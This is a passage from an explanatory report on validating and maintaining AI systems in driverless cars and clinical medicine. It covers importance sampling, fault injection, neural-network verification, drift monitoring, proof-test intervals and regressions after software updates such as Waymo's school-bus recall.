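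Testers also need to compare the conditions in which the car fails. If it stops in time in 98 percent of runs both on the track and in the simulator, but fails in rain on the track and in low sun in the simulator, the success rates match even though the simulator does not reproduce the track failures. A deeper problem is that testers can make these comparisons only for scenarios they can safely stage. They rely on simulation most for scenarios that are too dangerous or too rare to stage, where they have the least evidence that it is accurate.

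### Finding rare failures and estimating their rate

To find failures quickly, testers can use a search program that repeatedly changes a scenario to bring the car closer to hitting someone. The program might make a pedestrian step out slightly later or the road slightly wetter. This can uncover faults that random testing would almost never find, but it does not give a failure rate.

*Importance sampling* solves this by simulating difficult situations more often than they really occur and then correcting for it. The weight of each failure is the real probability of its situation divided by the probability used in the test:

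**estimated failure rate = (sum of the weights of all failures) / (number of runs)**

Suppose that in one of every 10,000 encounters with a pedestrian, somebody steps out from behind a van in heavy spray, and that the car hits one in 100 of these people but nobody else. The true failure rate is then one in a million encounters. If testers simulated encounters in their natural proportions, they would need about 100 million runs to see 100 failures.

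If they instead devote half of 20,000 runs to people stepping out in spray, they can expect about 100 failures in those 10,000 runs. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002, because the test made the situation 5,000 times more common. The weights add up to 0.02, and dividing by 20,000 runs gives a failure rate of one in a million. The estimate is about as precise as before, with 5,000 times fewer runs.

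The method depends on knowing how common each situation is. If people step out in spray ten times more often than the testers believe, the estimate will be ten times too low. It also depends on testing the right situations. Suppose the car has a second fault that causes a collision in one of every 100,000 ordinary encounters. The 10,000 ordinary runs would have a 90 percent chance of missing it. The testers would then report one failure in a million when the true rate is 11 in a million.

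Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues used a related method in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). They trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres at the moments most likely to expose a weakness, and weighted the results to keep the estimates unbiased. They then drove a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks while its software reacted to the simulated traffic. They reported that this was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in normal traffic. The accuracy of the estimates depends on the model of normal traffic used to calculate the weights.

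### Making the guard act

A guard that acts once in 1,000 hours gives testers very little to measure in ordinary driving, so they cause errors themselves, a method called *fault injection*. They can delete a pedestrian from the detector's output, freeze a camera image, delay a message or restart a computer while the car is moving. They record misses, late responses and failed recoveries, which all count toward the probability of failure on demand. Bansal and colleagues used fault injection when they made the driving AI miss a parked obstacle.

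The injected faults have to resemble real ones. Deleting a pedestrian from the AI's output leaves the guard's own sensors working, while real spray might blind both the AI and the guard. The deletion is also constant, whereas Uber's software in Tempe kept detecting the woman but changing her label. A guard could pass thousands of tests with such deletions and still fail when the AI's output is unstable. Testers therefore also need to inject faults into the raw sensor data and copy the kinds of error they saw when testing the detector.

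### Test tracks and supervised drives

Testers run the finished car on a track with real wet surfaces and sensor glare, usually with dummies in place of people. They measure stopping distances and reaction times that a simulator can only predict. Each run takes time to set up, so they can cover only a small part of the catalogue, and a dummy on a moving platform doesn't hesitate or turn back the way a person might.

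Testing on public roads exposes the software to situations missing from the catalogue. Developers can first run the software in *shadow mode*, in which it processes live sensor data and makes decisions but does not control the car. This exposes nobody to its mistakes, but it can't show how other road users would have reacted to its decisions or where the car would have been a few seconds later.

In a supervised trial, the software drives the car and a trained person takes over when necessary. Testers count these interventions and often simulate what would have happened without them. A low count may mean that the software is good or that the supervisor is slow to intervene, so counts are hard to compare between companies. The supervisor can also fail to intervene in time, as in the fatal 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona.

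### What a proof about a network establishes

Tests check individual inputs, while *formal verification* can prove that a property holds for every input in a range. The best-known networks checked this way are the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each of the 45 networks has 300 neurons and takes five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. It scores five possible instructions, and the one with the lowest score becomes the advice. One property to be proved is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching.

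A verifier starts with the full range of each input and calculates a range that is certain to contain every possible value at the next layer. If *a* and *b* both lie between 0 and 1, for example, 2*a* − *b* must lie between −1 and 2. The verifier repeats this for each layer of the network. If the final ranges show that "clear of conflict" can never have the lowest score, the property holds for every input. If the ranges are too wide to tell, the verifier splits the problem into smaller parts and tries again. It stops when it proves the property, finds a *counterexample* (an input that breaks the property), or runs out of time.

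*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu checks, with a limit of about two minutes per check. The tools proved the property in 139 checks and found a counterexample in 47. When researchers first ran these checks, some took days and some never finished.

The competition's main track had 3,373 checks on 467 networks. The best tool settled 94 percent of the checks, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The table shows its results on some of the tasks.

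| Task | Parameters per network | Property | Checks settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Safe instructions in given situations | 186 of 186 |
| Wear of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | Sensible estimates of remaining life | 62 of 62 |
| Power grid control | 4,000 to 680,000 | Limits on voltage and power flow | 68 of 69 |
| Image classification (100 classes) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 160 of 200 |

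The organisers of the image task had removed the easiest images, so the tool can do better than its result of 160 out of 200 suggests. The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, and the properties for it covered changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. Size alone therefore no longer rules out a proof, although the National Academies were right that the provable properties are narrow. An object detector in the competition took images of 52 by 52 pixels and had a much smaller core than the original design. The detector that Herd and colleagues tested takes images with almost 400 times as many pixels.

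Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One image classifier in the competition was right on 84 percent of unaltered images. It was provably right on 66 percent when every pixel could change by up to 2 steps on a 255-step brightness scale. A version trained to withstand changes of 8 steps was right on 57 percent of unaltered images and provably right on 35 percent.

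Verifiers are software and can have faults too. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One newcomer gave 955 such answers because of a late bug, and the winner gave one. The runner-up gave none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce checkable proofs, so that users would not have to trust the tools.

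Even a correct ACAS Xu proof covers only the network's calculations. It does not show that the sensors measured the distance correctly, that a series of instructions will keep two aircraft apart, or that the ten properties are the ones that matter.

### Could proof replace the other safeguards?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes extending proof from single networks to whole systems. Developers would write a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier would then produce a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in that world model. The guarantee could be probabilistic, such as a limit on the chance of a collision.

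They argue that an AI system may behave differently in situations the testers left out, whereas a proof covers every situation in the world model. Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one, so people could let an untrusted AI search for proofs and check the results with a small, reliable program. The success of an AI-written verifier in the 2026 competition makes it more plausible that AI could do much of this work.

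The main objection to formal proof is that some specifications are hard to write. Properties for ACAS Xu are easy to write because its inputs are physical quantities such as distance and speed. A pedestrian detector's inputs are pixels, and it is hard to define a person in pixels. The National Academies raise the same problem for cars, asking how anyone would specify that an image contains one. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, call the difference between what people intend and what they specify a *semantic gap*. Proving that a system meets its specification can't close that gap.

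Supporters can reply that the specification doesn't need to mention pixels. It could require that the car never hits a person, with both represented by their positions in the world model. This makes the specification simple but the world model harder to build, because it has to describe every image a camera might produce of a person in a given position.

One task in the competition is a small version of this approach. A network generates camera images of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the verifier checks whether a second network estimates that distance correctly. The property is defined in metres instead of pixels. The best tools settled 20 of 21 checks, proving 8 and finding counterexamples for 12. But each proof covers only images that the first network can generate, so it doesn't cover a vehicle half hidden by spray if the network never generates one.

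Proof is most convincing for systems such as the geofenced drone, whose surroundings engineers can describe in a few equations, but simple guards already work well for those systems. For a car in city traffic, the guarantee would depend on a world model that developers could test only against observations of real streets. Proof could replace many tests of a network's calculations, and it may soon be practical enough to do so routinely, but it can't yet replace the guard or the tests of perception.

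### Assumptions that nobody can check before release

The National Academies explain that a novelty detector can pass its tests and still miss new kinds of object because neural networks tend to learn only the features they need for their training task. If the people in the training images differ in height, clothing and speed but are all upright, the network may never learn to represent posture. The novelty detector could then mistake someone lying in the road for ordinary road, even if it had caught every unfamiliar object in the test.

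Collecting images of people lying down would fix this gap, but developers can only collect data for gaps they have thought of. The same problem affects the component that detects when the car has left its operational design domain, since its test data has to represent every important way of leaving. The National Academies found that the validity of learned components depends on the training data covering every important way unfamiliar objects and conditions can differ from familiar ones, and that developers cannot check this before deployment.

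## How monitoring and scheduled checks find what has changed

A safety case rests on some assumptions that nobody can check before release, and on others that hold at release but fail later. A developer might reply that the second problem can't affect a *frozen* model, one whose weights stay fixed after release, because the same input will always produce the same output, so a model that passed its tests in March would pass them again in December.

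That is true of the tests, but the purpose of testing was to estimate an error rate in use, which depends on more than the model:

**error rate = sum over all situations of (share of use × error rate in that situation)**

Freezing a model can at best keep its error rate constant within each situation. The car in the earlier example, which fails only in heavy rain, will fail ten times as often with the same software in a city with ten times as much heavy rain.

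*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. According to the National Academies, learned components are highly vulnerable to it because training tends to reach a low overall error rate by accepting more errors on rare cases, so errors increase when those cases become common.

### What changes when the model doesn't

The environment can change, as when new kinds of vehicle appear on the roads or new diseases appear in hospitals. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) reports that a widely used algorithm for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, began to produce more alerts early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Patients were sicker than before, and more of them died in hospital.

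People can also start using the system differently. Vanderbilt University Medical Center runs a model that estimates a patient's risk of suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt within 30 days. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, report that in the model's first year staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one who went on to have such thoughts or make an attempt. In February 2021 the hospital began to apply the model to a much broader group of patients, and the number rose to 136, though it was only 22 among the original group.

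Sensors and other hardware change when they wear out, get dirty or are replaced. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports differences between machines, so a hospital that buys a new one may get different results from the same AI. In pathology, a new scanner or a different way of staining tissue can have a similar effect.

Finally, the software or data that feeds the model can change. The Israeli health provider Clalit uses a model with 48 inputs to predict which patients will need hospital care. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes how Clalit's monitoring caught a shift in one input, the blood test results for the enzyme LDH. Analysts reran the model on data from June 2023 to September 2024, with and without a correction for the shifted values, and concluded that such a change would degrade the model's performance if it went undetected.

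Users sometimes wrongly assume that a model is frozen. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) cites a study in which GPT-4 answered the same radiology exam questions several months apart and changed 25.5 percent of its answers. Some of these changes may be random, since language models often give different answers to the same question. But a hospital that uses a model over the internet may not know when the supplier alters it. Installed products change too. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis of radiology AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in which 44.9 percent had received software updates.

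Freezing a model still makes it easier to find the cause of a decline in performance, because engineers can rule out a change to the model itself. In steady surroundings, a frozen model may also go for years without needing revision. The objection is therefore partly right about revision, but someone still has to check that the surroundings are steady.

### What inputs and outputs can reveal

Input monitoring compares recent data with the data from training or from an earlier period. A common measure is the standardised difference, which is the change in an input's average divided by its standard deviation. If a blood value used to average 200 with a standard deviation of 50 and now averages 210, the standardised difference is 0.2. Kolla and colleagues treated anything above 0.1 as a large shift. Simpler checks count missing inputs and measure how late others arrive. All of these checks can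 be done as soon as the model runs.

An alarm about a shifted input does not show that the model has become less accurate, because that input may hardly affect the model's answers. Kolla and colleagues studied an algorithm that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to identify patients at high risk of hospitalisation or death. They found that 19 of its inputs had shifted markedly, including hospital admissions and the use of telehealth. When they removed the suspect inputs and retrained the algorithm, its performance declined as much as the original's over the same period.

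Input monitoring can also miss a harmful change, because the inputs may look the same even when their relationship to the right answer has changed. This is called *concept drift*. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* gives the example of new treatment guidelines. If doctors begin to treat a condition more effectively, patients with the same test results will have a lower risk than before, and a model trained on the old outcomes will overestimate their risk.

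Output monitoring tracks the model's answers, for example how often it flags a chest X-ray as abnormal. One method is the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which several research groups have applied to medical AI, according to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*. Suppose a model reads 100 X-rays a day and normally flags 10. Each day the hospital adds the number of flags minus 12 to a running total, which it never lets fall below zero, and it investigates when the total reaches 15. If the model starts flagging 15 X-rays a day, the total grows by about three a day and reaches the limit in about five days. A single day with 15 or more flags would be weak evidence of a change, since it happens by chance about one day in 14 even at the normal rate.

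The chart doesn't show why the flags have increased. The cause may be a faulty scanner or a real outbreak of pneumonia. If the model starts flagging more healthy patients and fewer sick ones, the total can also stay the same, so the chart won't show that the model has become less accurate.

Other models can also check the answers. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) built and tested, on 2,919 scans, a group of models that examine the same brain scans as a commercial product and use their agreement to judge how far to trust its answer. This method is attractive for hospitals because it requires neither the true diagnosis nor access to the product's inner workings. It is weakest against errors that the models share, and experiments on redundancy suggest that such errors are common.

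### Why confirmed outcomes arrive late or not at all

The only direct way to tell whether a model has become less accurate is to compare its outputs with confirmed outcomes, which can take a long time to obtain. A hospital can soon check a prediction that a patient will be transferred to intensive care within 24 hours. But a cancer that both the radiologist and the AI missed may not be found until the woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screening. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* followed women for 39 months to count such cases. A hospital that waited as long would not know until 2029 how well its AI had performed in 2026.

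Some outcomes never reach the people monitoring the system. If radiologists read every X-ray alongside the AI, their disagreements with it reveal some of its mistakes. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that this check disappears when the AI reports normal X-rays without a radiologist, and suggests that radiologists re-read a random selection of them. A hospital may also wrongly record a good outcome for a patient who went to another hospital.

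The model's own success can also distort the record. If it warns that a patient is about to deteriorate, nurses act on the warning, and the patient recovers, the record shows a warning without a deterioration, which looks like a false alarm. The model therefore appears less accurate when staff respond well, and retraining on such records could teach it not to flag patients like those its warnings had saved. Davis and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems of maintaining clinical models.

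Many hospitals and suppliers don't monitor AI systems after deployment. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a finding that only 9 percent of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA include a plan for post-deployment surveillance. Fang and colleagues say radiology AI commonly goes unmonitored once it is in use.

### How many cases it takes to notice a decline

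Suppose a model detected 95 percent of cases of a disease before release and now detects 90 percent, so it misses twice as many. The hospital can detect this drop in sensitivity only from patients who turn out to have the disease, however many healthy people the model examines.

With 170 confirmed cases, a model still at 95 percent will miss 8 or 9 on average, and one that has fallen to 90 percent will miss 17. The hospital might decide to investigate if the model misses 14 or more. By the binomial formula, this rule gives about a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed and an 81 percent chance of detecting the fall if it has happened. A similar rule would be unreliable with only 20 cases, because the expected numbers of misses would be one and two, too close to tell apart reliably.

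A hospital that confirms ten cases a month needs 17 months to collect 170, plus the wait for the last outcomes. During that time the model misses eight or nine more patients than it would have at 95 percent sensitivity. To check whether sensitivity has fallen among women or among patients over 80 as well, the hospital needs about 170 cases from each group.

Random re-reading takes a lot of work. If 2 percent of patients have the disease, finding 170 cases takes 8,500 patients, and radiologists would have to re-read every X-ray in that group that the AI had called normal. Hospitals can pool their results to get an answer sooner, but the average may then hide a decline at one hospital. Each monthly check of the running count also adds another chance of a false alarm. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring* argues for building formal statistical tests into routine monitoring, partly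 because they make better use of scarce outcome data.

### What happened to clinical models in use

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence of decline. The study followed four models in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models, their thresholds or their intended use. The table compares their performance before release with their performance from the seventh month of use onward. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The calibration slope is 1 when predicted risks are spread as widely as they should be. Below 1, high predictions tend to be too high and low ones too low.

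| Model's task | Usual wait for the outcome | AUROC, before and after | Calibration slope, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 1–3 days | 0.82 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 3–14 days | 0.80 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.69 |
| Diagnostic support | 2–8 weeks | 0.84 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.85 |
| Risk estimates from scans | 7–30 days | 0.86 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.89 |

The diagnostic model's ranking of patients was nearly stable, but its calibration worsened. The ward and sepsis models' calibration had clearly worsened within six months, while their AUROC had fallen by only 0.01. A hospital that watched only the AUROC would have noticed the problem late. Calibration matters wherever staff act on a fixed threshold, such as a 20 percent risk, because a model can rank patients correctly and still put too many or too few above it. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* describes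 a similar result for models of acute kidney injury over nine years.

Missing and late inputs tracked the loss of calibration more closely than changes in the patients' demographics did. They tended to appear before or alongside the decline, so they could have served as an early warning. A single author found these associations in one organisation, and four models are too few to show what usually happens. Part of the gap between test results and performance in use may have existed from the first day of use. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a review of AI for detecting brain haemorrhage, found sensitivity 7.0 to 8.1 percent lower in practice than on benchmarks, but that comparison doesn't measure change over time. Kopanitsa's ward model did get worse while in use, as its slope fell from 0.88 in the first six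 months to 0.71 afterwards.

The veterans' algorithm is a much larger case, with 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million people. It ranks patients by risk, and Kolla and colleagues examined the top tenth. They recalculated the scores for several years, including some before the algorithm's release in January 2019. Of the patients flagged at the end of 2016, 18.3 percent went into hospital or died within 90 days, compared with 14.3 percent of those flagged at the end of 2020. This drop meant about 18,000 more false alarms, on top of roughly 450,000.

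The algorithm was hardly any worse at ranking patients, though. It caught about 48 percent of the hospitalisations and deaths in both years, but the share of patients with these outcomes fell from 3.8 to 3.0 percent. If an algorithm always flags a tenth of patients and catches 48 percent of a 3 percent group, about 14 percent of its flags will be right. The fall in outcomes therefore explains nearly the whole decline in the share of correct flags. The extra false flags still waste staff time, but the obvious remedy is to flag fewer patients. The study found no significant drift before the pandemic.

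Vanderbilt's model of hospital readmissions, by contrast, stayed accurate from January 2018 to March 2022, apart from a possible trend in the last year towards fewer readmissions than predicted. Davis and colleagues note that this could mean either that the model was getting worse or that care was improving. In India, an algorithm that looks for diabetic eye disease has examined more than 600,000 patients. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a random sample of 4,537 and found that it detected 97.0 percent of severe cases. Several of the researchers worked for Google, which developed the algorithm. A single check can't show a trend, but this one shows that a model can perform very well in routine use.

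Decline is therefore common but not inevitable. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study that found decline in 91 percent of 128 combinations of models and data sets, but warns against reading that figure as the share of medical tools that will degrade.

### Following a breach back to the safety case

Fatal crashes involving driverless cars are obvious immediately, but they are so rare that a company can't wait for enough of them to detect a change, so it needs to count something that goes wrong more often.

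A *safety performance indicator* (SPI) is a measured quantity with a threshold that, when crossed, casts doubt on a claim in the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a claim that a car keeps a metre away from pedestrians, which supports the claim that it will not hit them. A car that passes someone at 80 centimetres has violated the first claim even if it hurts nobody. Each of Waymo's school bus violations in Austin likewise contradicted any claim that its cars stop for school buses, whether or not anyone was hurt.

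One metre is a fairly low threshold. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) cites clearances of 0.9 to 2.0 metres for drivers overtaking pedestrians. Vehicles on narrow streets would constantly breach a two-metre threshold, and a threshold of 20 centimetres would give hardly any warning before a collision.

The number of breaches also needs a limit. Suppose the safety case allows one breach in every 10,000 passes, and a fleet of 1,000 cars makes two million passes a month, or 2,000 per car. The fleet's limit is then 200 breaches a month. If one car has 12 and the rest are normal, that car probably has a dirty or misaligned sensor, and a technician should look at it. If the fleet has 600 spread over many cars, the fault is more likely in the design or the safety case.

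Engineers would then work down from the broken claim to the claims that support it. The claim about the one-metre gap might rest on three others: that the car detects pedestrians early enough, that it predicts where they will walk, and that it steers accurately. Engineers can replay the recordings and sort the 600 breaches by which of these failed. If most happened at dusk because the detector found people late, the test results for dusk no longer support the claim about detection. Engineers also have to work upwards and check whether the claim that the car will not hit pedestrians still holds with less margin than they had assumed. An SPI doesn't stop the car, which is the guard's function, and it doesn't choose the repair.

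As with test results, it helps to keep separate counts for each kind of situation. The method proposed by Herd and colleagues also handles uncertainty about the conditions. If the car makes a mistake when it calculates a 70 percent probability that rain is falling, the method adds 0.7 of a failure to the record for rain and 0.3 to the record for dry weather.

The most serious weakness of this kind of SPI is that the car usually measures the gap with its own perception. If it never detects a pedestrian, it records no breach, however close it came. Engineers need an independent measurement, such as a slower and more thorough analysis of the stored sensor data. *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking* (2021) took measurements from video to check a rule on overtaking in the UK Highway Code, but had not yet fully turned them into automatic checks.

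### Why a rarely used guard needs proof tests

SPIs work for behaviour that happens often. A guard that should act once a year may develop a fault that no routine measurement reveals, because on an ordinary day the guard does nothing whether or not it works. For example, a knock from a kerb may have turned its lidar slightly, or a valve in the emergency brake may have stuck. The fault may go unnoticed until the guard fails to prevent an accident.

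A *proof test* is a scheduled test for such hidden faults. A depot might place a target in front of each car and check that the guard signals the brakes to engage and that they respond.

The value of regular testing follows from a short calculation. Suppose hidden faults arise at a constant rate λ per hour, and every test finds and repairs any fault. The chance that the guard is broken *t* hours after a test is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), which is close to λ*t* when that number is small. It rises from zero just after one test to λ*T* just before the next, where *T* is the time between tests, so the average is half of that:

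**average probability of failure on demand ≈ hidden-fault rate × test interval / 2**

With one hidden fault per million hours, the results are as follows.

| Time between tests | Hours | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 730 | 0.0004 |
| One year | 8,760 | 0.004 |
| Five years without a test | 43,800 | 0.02 |

The approximation holds when demands are much rarer than tests, so a test usually reveals a fault before a demand does. If the guard had to act every hour, the first demand after a fault would expose it, probably through an accident, and monthly tests would make almost no difference.

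These probabilities are large compared with the targets for a driverless car. In an earlier example, the guard and fallback were allowed to fail in at most 3 of every 100,000 dangerous situations. To meet that limit with this hidden-fault rate, the car would need a proof test every 60 hours, even if a working guard never missed anything. Cars would therefore have to run the test automatically, perhaps each time they start.

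Real tests also find only some faults. A test with a parked car, for example, might check the lidar and the computer but not whether the brakes can stop the car at full speed. If the monthly test finds 90 percent of faults and the rest stay hidden until an overhaul every five years, the average probability is about 0.0025, seven times the value in the first row of the table.

The formula covers faults that appear over time but not design errors, which are present from the start. A guard that could never recognise a cyclist at dusk will pass the same proof test every month.

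### What should set the interval

Organisations can review a system on fixed dates or in response to events. Fixed dates suit slow, unannounced changes, such as the loss of calibration in Kopanitsa's models, but they can delay the discovery of other changes. If Vanderbilt had reviewed its suicide model only every January, it would have waited 11 months to learn what happened in February 2021. A rule requiring a new check for any new group of patients would have prompted one before the change.

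*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends such rules for changes in scanner, staining, workflow and software. These rules depend on the right person hearing about the change, but a laboratory that replaces an instrument may not know that a model in another department uses its results. An alarm from input or output monitoring can also trigger a review, which helps when nobody has reported the change.

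Sebin and Karaman Sebin combine both approaches. They propose monitoring the model on a schedule, doing extra reviews after any change of model, data or version, and attending to serious incidents immediately, with thresholds chosen in advance. They say these safeguards still need testing, and acknowledge that there is little evidence so far that such governance reduces harm to patients.

The right interval between scheduled checks depends on how much harm could build up before someone notices a change. A change that begins at a random moment goes unexamined for half the interval on average, and the organisation then has to wait for outcomes. An interval that would allow one extra missed diagnosis in that time may be tolerable, but one that would allow a hundred is not.

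Checking more often helps only if each check has enough new data. The hospital that confirms ten cases a month learns little from reviewing sensitivity monthly instead of yearly, because it has too few cases. It would do better to pool its results with other hospitals or to rely more on inputs, which it can check every day with little effort.

The hidden-fault rate and the probability of failure that the safety case allows determine how often a guard needs testing, but the test itself can add risk. Suppose a plant keeps running while technicians switch the guard off for an hour to test it. A monthly test then leaves the plant unprotected for one hour in 730. That is a probability of 0.0014, more than three times the 0.0004 from hidden faults. The sum of these probabilities is lowest when the interval is √(2 × test duration / hidden-fault rate), or about two months in this case. Testing more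 often would make the plant less safe, unless it shuts down during the test or a second guard protects it.

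## How to revise a deployed system without adding new faults

A revision can introduce a new fault. Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses in September 2025 because of a software update, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the company submitted to NHTSA. The cars already had a feature that stopped them from holding up priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. Afterward, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way, and drove on while the stop arm was still out.

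Engineers call this a *regression*, meaning that a change breaks something that used to work. The filing does not say that the new predictions were less accurate, and they may have been better on average. Bloomfield and Rushby note that failures in complex systems often come from unexpected interactions among components that each work as specified.

### Restricting operation while engineers look for the cause

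Waymo's monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. On 30 October, a company committee approved a *hotfix*, a small update outside the normal release schedule. All 3,067 affected vehicles had it by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

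The filing lists no restriction on where or when the cars drove during those weeks. Before the recall, the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving at times when children board and leave buses. Tanya Topka, who directs defect investigations at NHTSA, wrote to ask whether Waymo would do so.

Waymo responded much faster to floods. On 20 April 2026, one of its cars detected water that might be too deep on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) says the water washed the empty car into a creek, and that another car had been stranded in San Antonio earlier that month. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo used weather controls and map changes on 20 April to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. This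 narrowed the operational design domain without changing how the cars drove, so it carried little risk of a regression.

When a robotaxi is out of service, its passengers may take a human-driven car instead, which is more likely to crash. That is a good reason not to stop a whole service over a rare fault. It is a much weaker argument against keeping robotaxis off freeways, or off school streets for two hours a day, because most of the service continues.

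Engineers also have to decide when to lift a restriction. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put measures in place, including better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes under construction by driving between the cones. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it had identified and dealt with the root causes. The second condition is better, because a measure aimed at one route into a construction zone may leave others open.

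### Finding the cause and the claims it affects

To find the cause, engineers can replay the recorded sensor data through the old and new software, swapping one component at a time. If the failure disappears when they put the old prediction component back, the change to that component probably triggered it. If the fault was also in the old software, they have to vary the scene instead, for example by moving the cones or removing the other traffic.

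Waymo said its cars entered construction zones because the software failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Better recognition would not help a car that recognised the zone and drove in anyway. Waymo therefore changed both recognition and priorities, and made the cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone. The slower speed gives some protection even when recognition is uncertain.

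Before engineers release a change, they need an *impact analysis*, which identifies every claim in the safety case that depends on the part they are changing. For Waymo's August release, engineers would have needed to trace the effects of the change from the prediction of other road users, to the calculation of whether the car was blocking a bus, to the decision to move, to the claim that the car stays stopped for school buses. An analysis that stopped at prediction would have led them to test only prediction.

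A revised system's safety can also depend on people. In January 2026, a Waymo passed a school bus because a remote worker gave it a wrong answer, although every car had had the hotfix for eight weeks. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) adds that five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus. The safety claim about school buses therefore depends partly on how remote workers see the scene and how well they answer, which a review of the software alone would miss.

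A smaller change usually affects fewer claims. If a hospital's model still ranks patients well but its risk estimates have become too high, engineers can leave the network unchanged and apply a correction that lowers every estimate without changing the ranking. They then have to recheck the estimates and the alarm threshold but not the ranking. This correction would not have been enough for the sepsis model in Kopanitsa's study, because its ranking had also worsened.

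### Why retraining breaks cases that used to work

In conventional software, engineers can often change one function without affecting the rest. A neural network uses many of the same weights for every input, so an adjustment that improves its answers for one kind of image can change its answers for others. Training reduces the total error, so a step that corrects ten cases and breaks six still counts as progress. If engineers train only on new cases, the network can lose much of its earlier ability, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Even retraining on the same data from a different random starting point changes which cases the network gets wrong.

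Suppose engineers retrain a pedestrian detector and test both versions on the same 10,000 people.

| | New version finds | New version misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version found | 9,350 | 150 | 9,500 |
| Old version missed | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

The share of people found rises from 95 to 96 percent, but the new version misses 150 people whom the old one found. Those 150 could be spread across all kinds of people or concentrated in one group. If the test includes 100 wheelchair users, of whom the old version found 90, and the new version misses 40 of those 90, it may find only half of the wheelchair users, and the overall average would not show this.

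Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021) measured such reversals in *Positive-Congruent Training*. When a larger image classifier replaced a smaller one, the error rate fell from about 30 to about 25 percent, yet roughly 4 percent of all images went from right to wrong. About one in six of the larger network's errors was therefore new. The two networks had different designs, so the figure may not apply to a detector that engineers retrain with a little more data. The researchers reduced the reversals by giving extra weight in training to images the old network had classified correctly, which somewhat lowered overall accuracy.

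Retraining a detector can also cause faults in components that nobody changed. If the new detector gives higher confidence scores, the old threshold will let through more false alarms. If it makes a new kind of mistake, the guard may face situations that its tests never covered.

### Which tests to repeat

*Regression tests* repeat earlier tests after a change to check whether anything has stopped working. Engineers need to compare the versions case by case, as in the table, and separately for each important group. If a random sample of 3,000 cases that used to work contains no reversals, the upper bound on the share of reversals is one in 1,000 by the rule of three. Engineers also need to repeat the tests of the guard and the whole vehicle wherever the impact analysis shows that the change could affect them.

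Recordings of the original incident make a poor test if engineers have also used them for training, because the new version may have just learned those scenes. The National Academies describe a loop in which, when a system encounters a new kind of object, developers collect both training and verification data for it, retrain the perception system and adapt the control system to respond properly.

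A test set also becomes less reliable as developers reuse it. Suppose an inadequate version has a 5 percent chance of passing a test by luck. If developers try 20 such versions with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. A final test on data that no earlier attempt has used guards against this.

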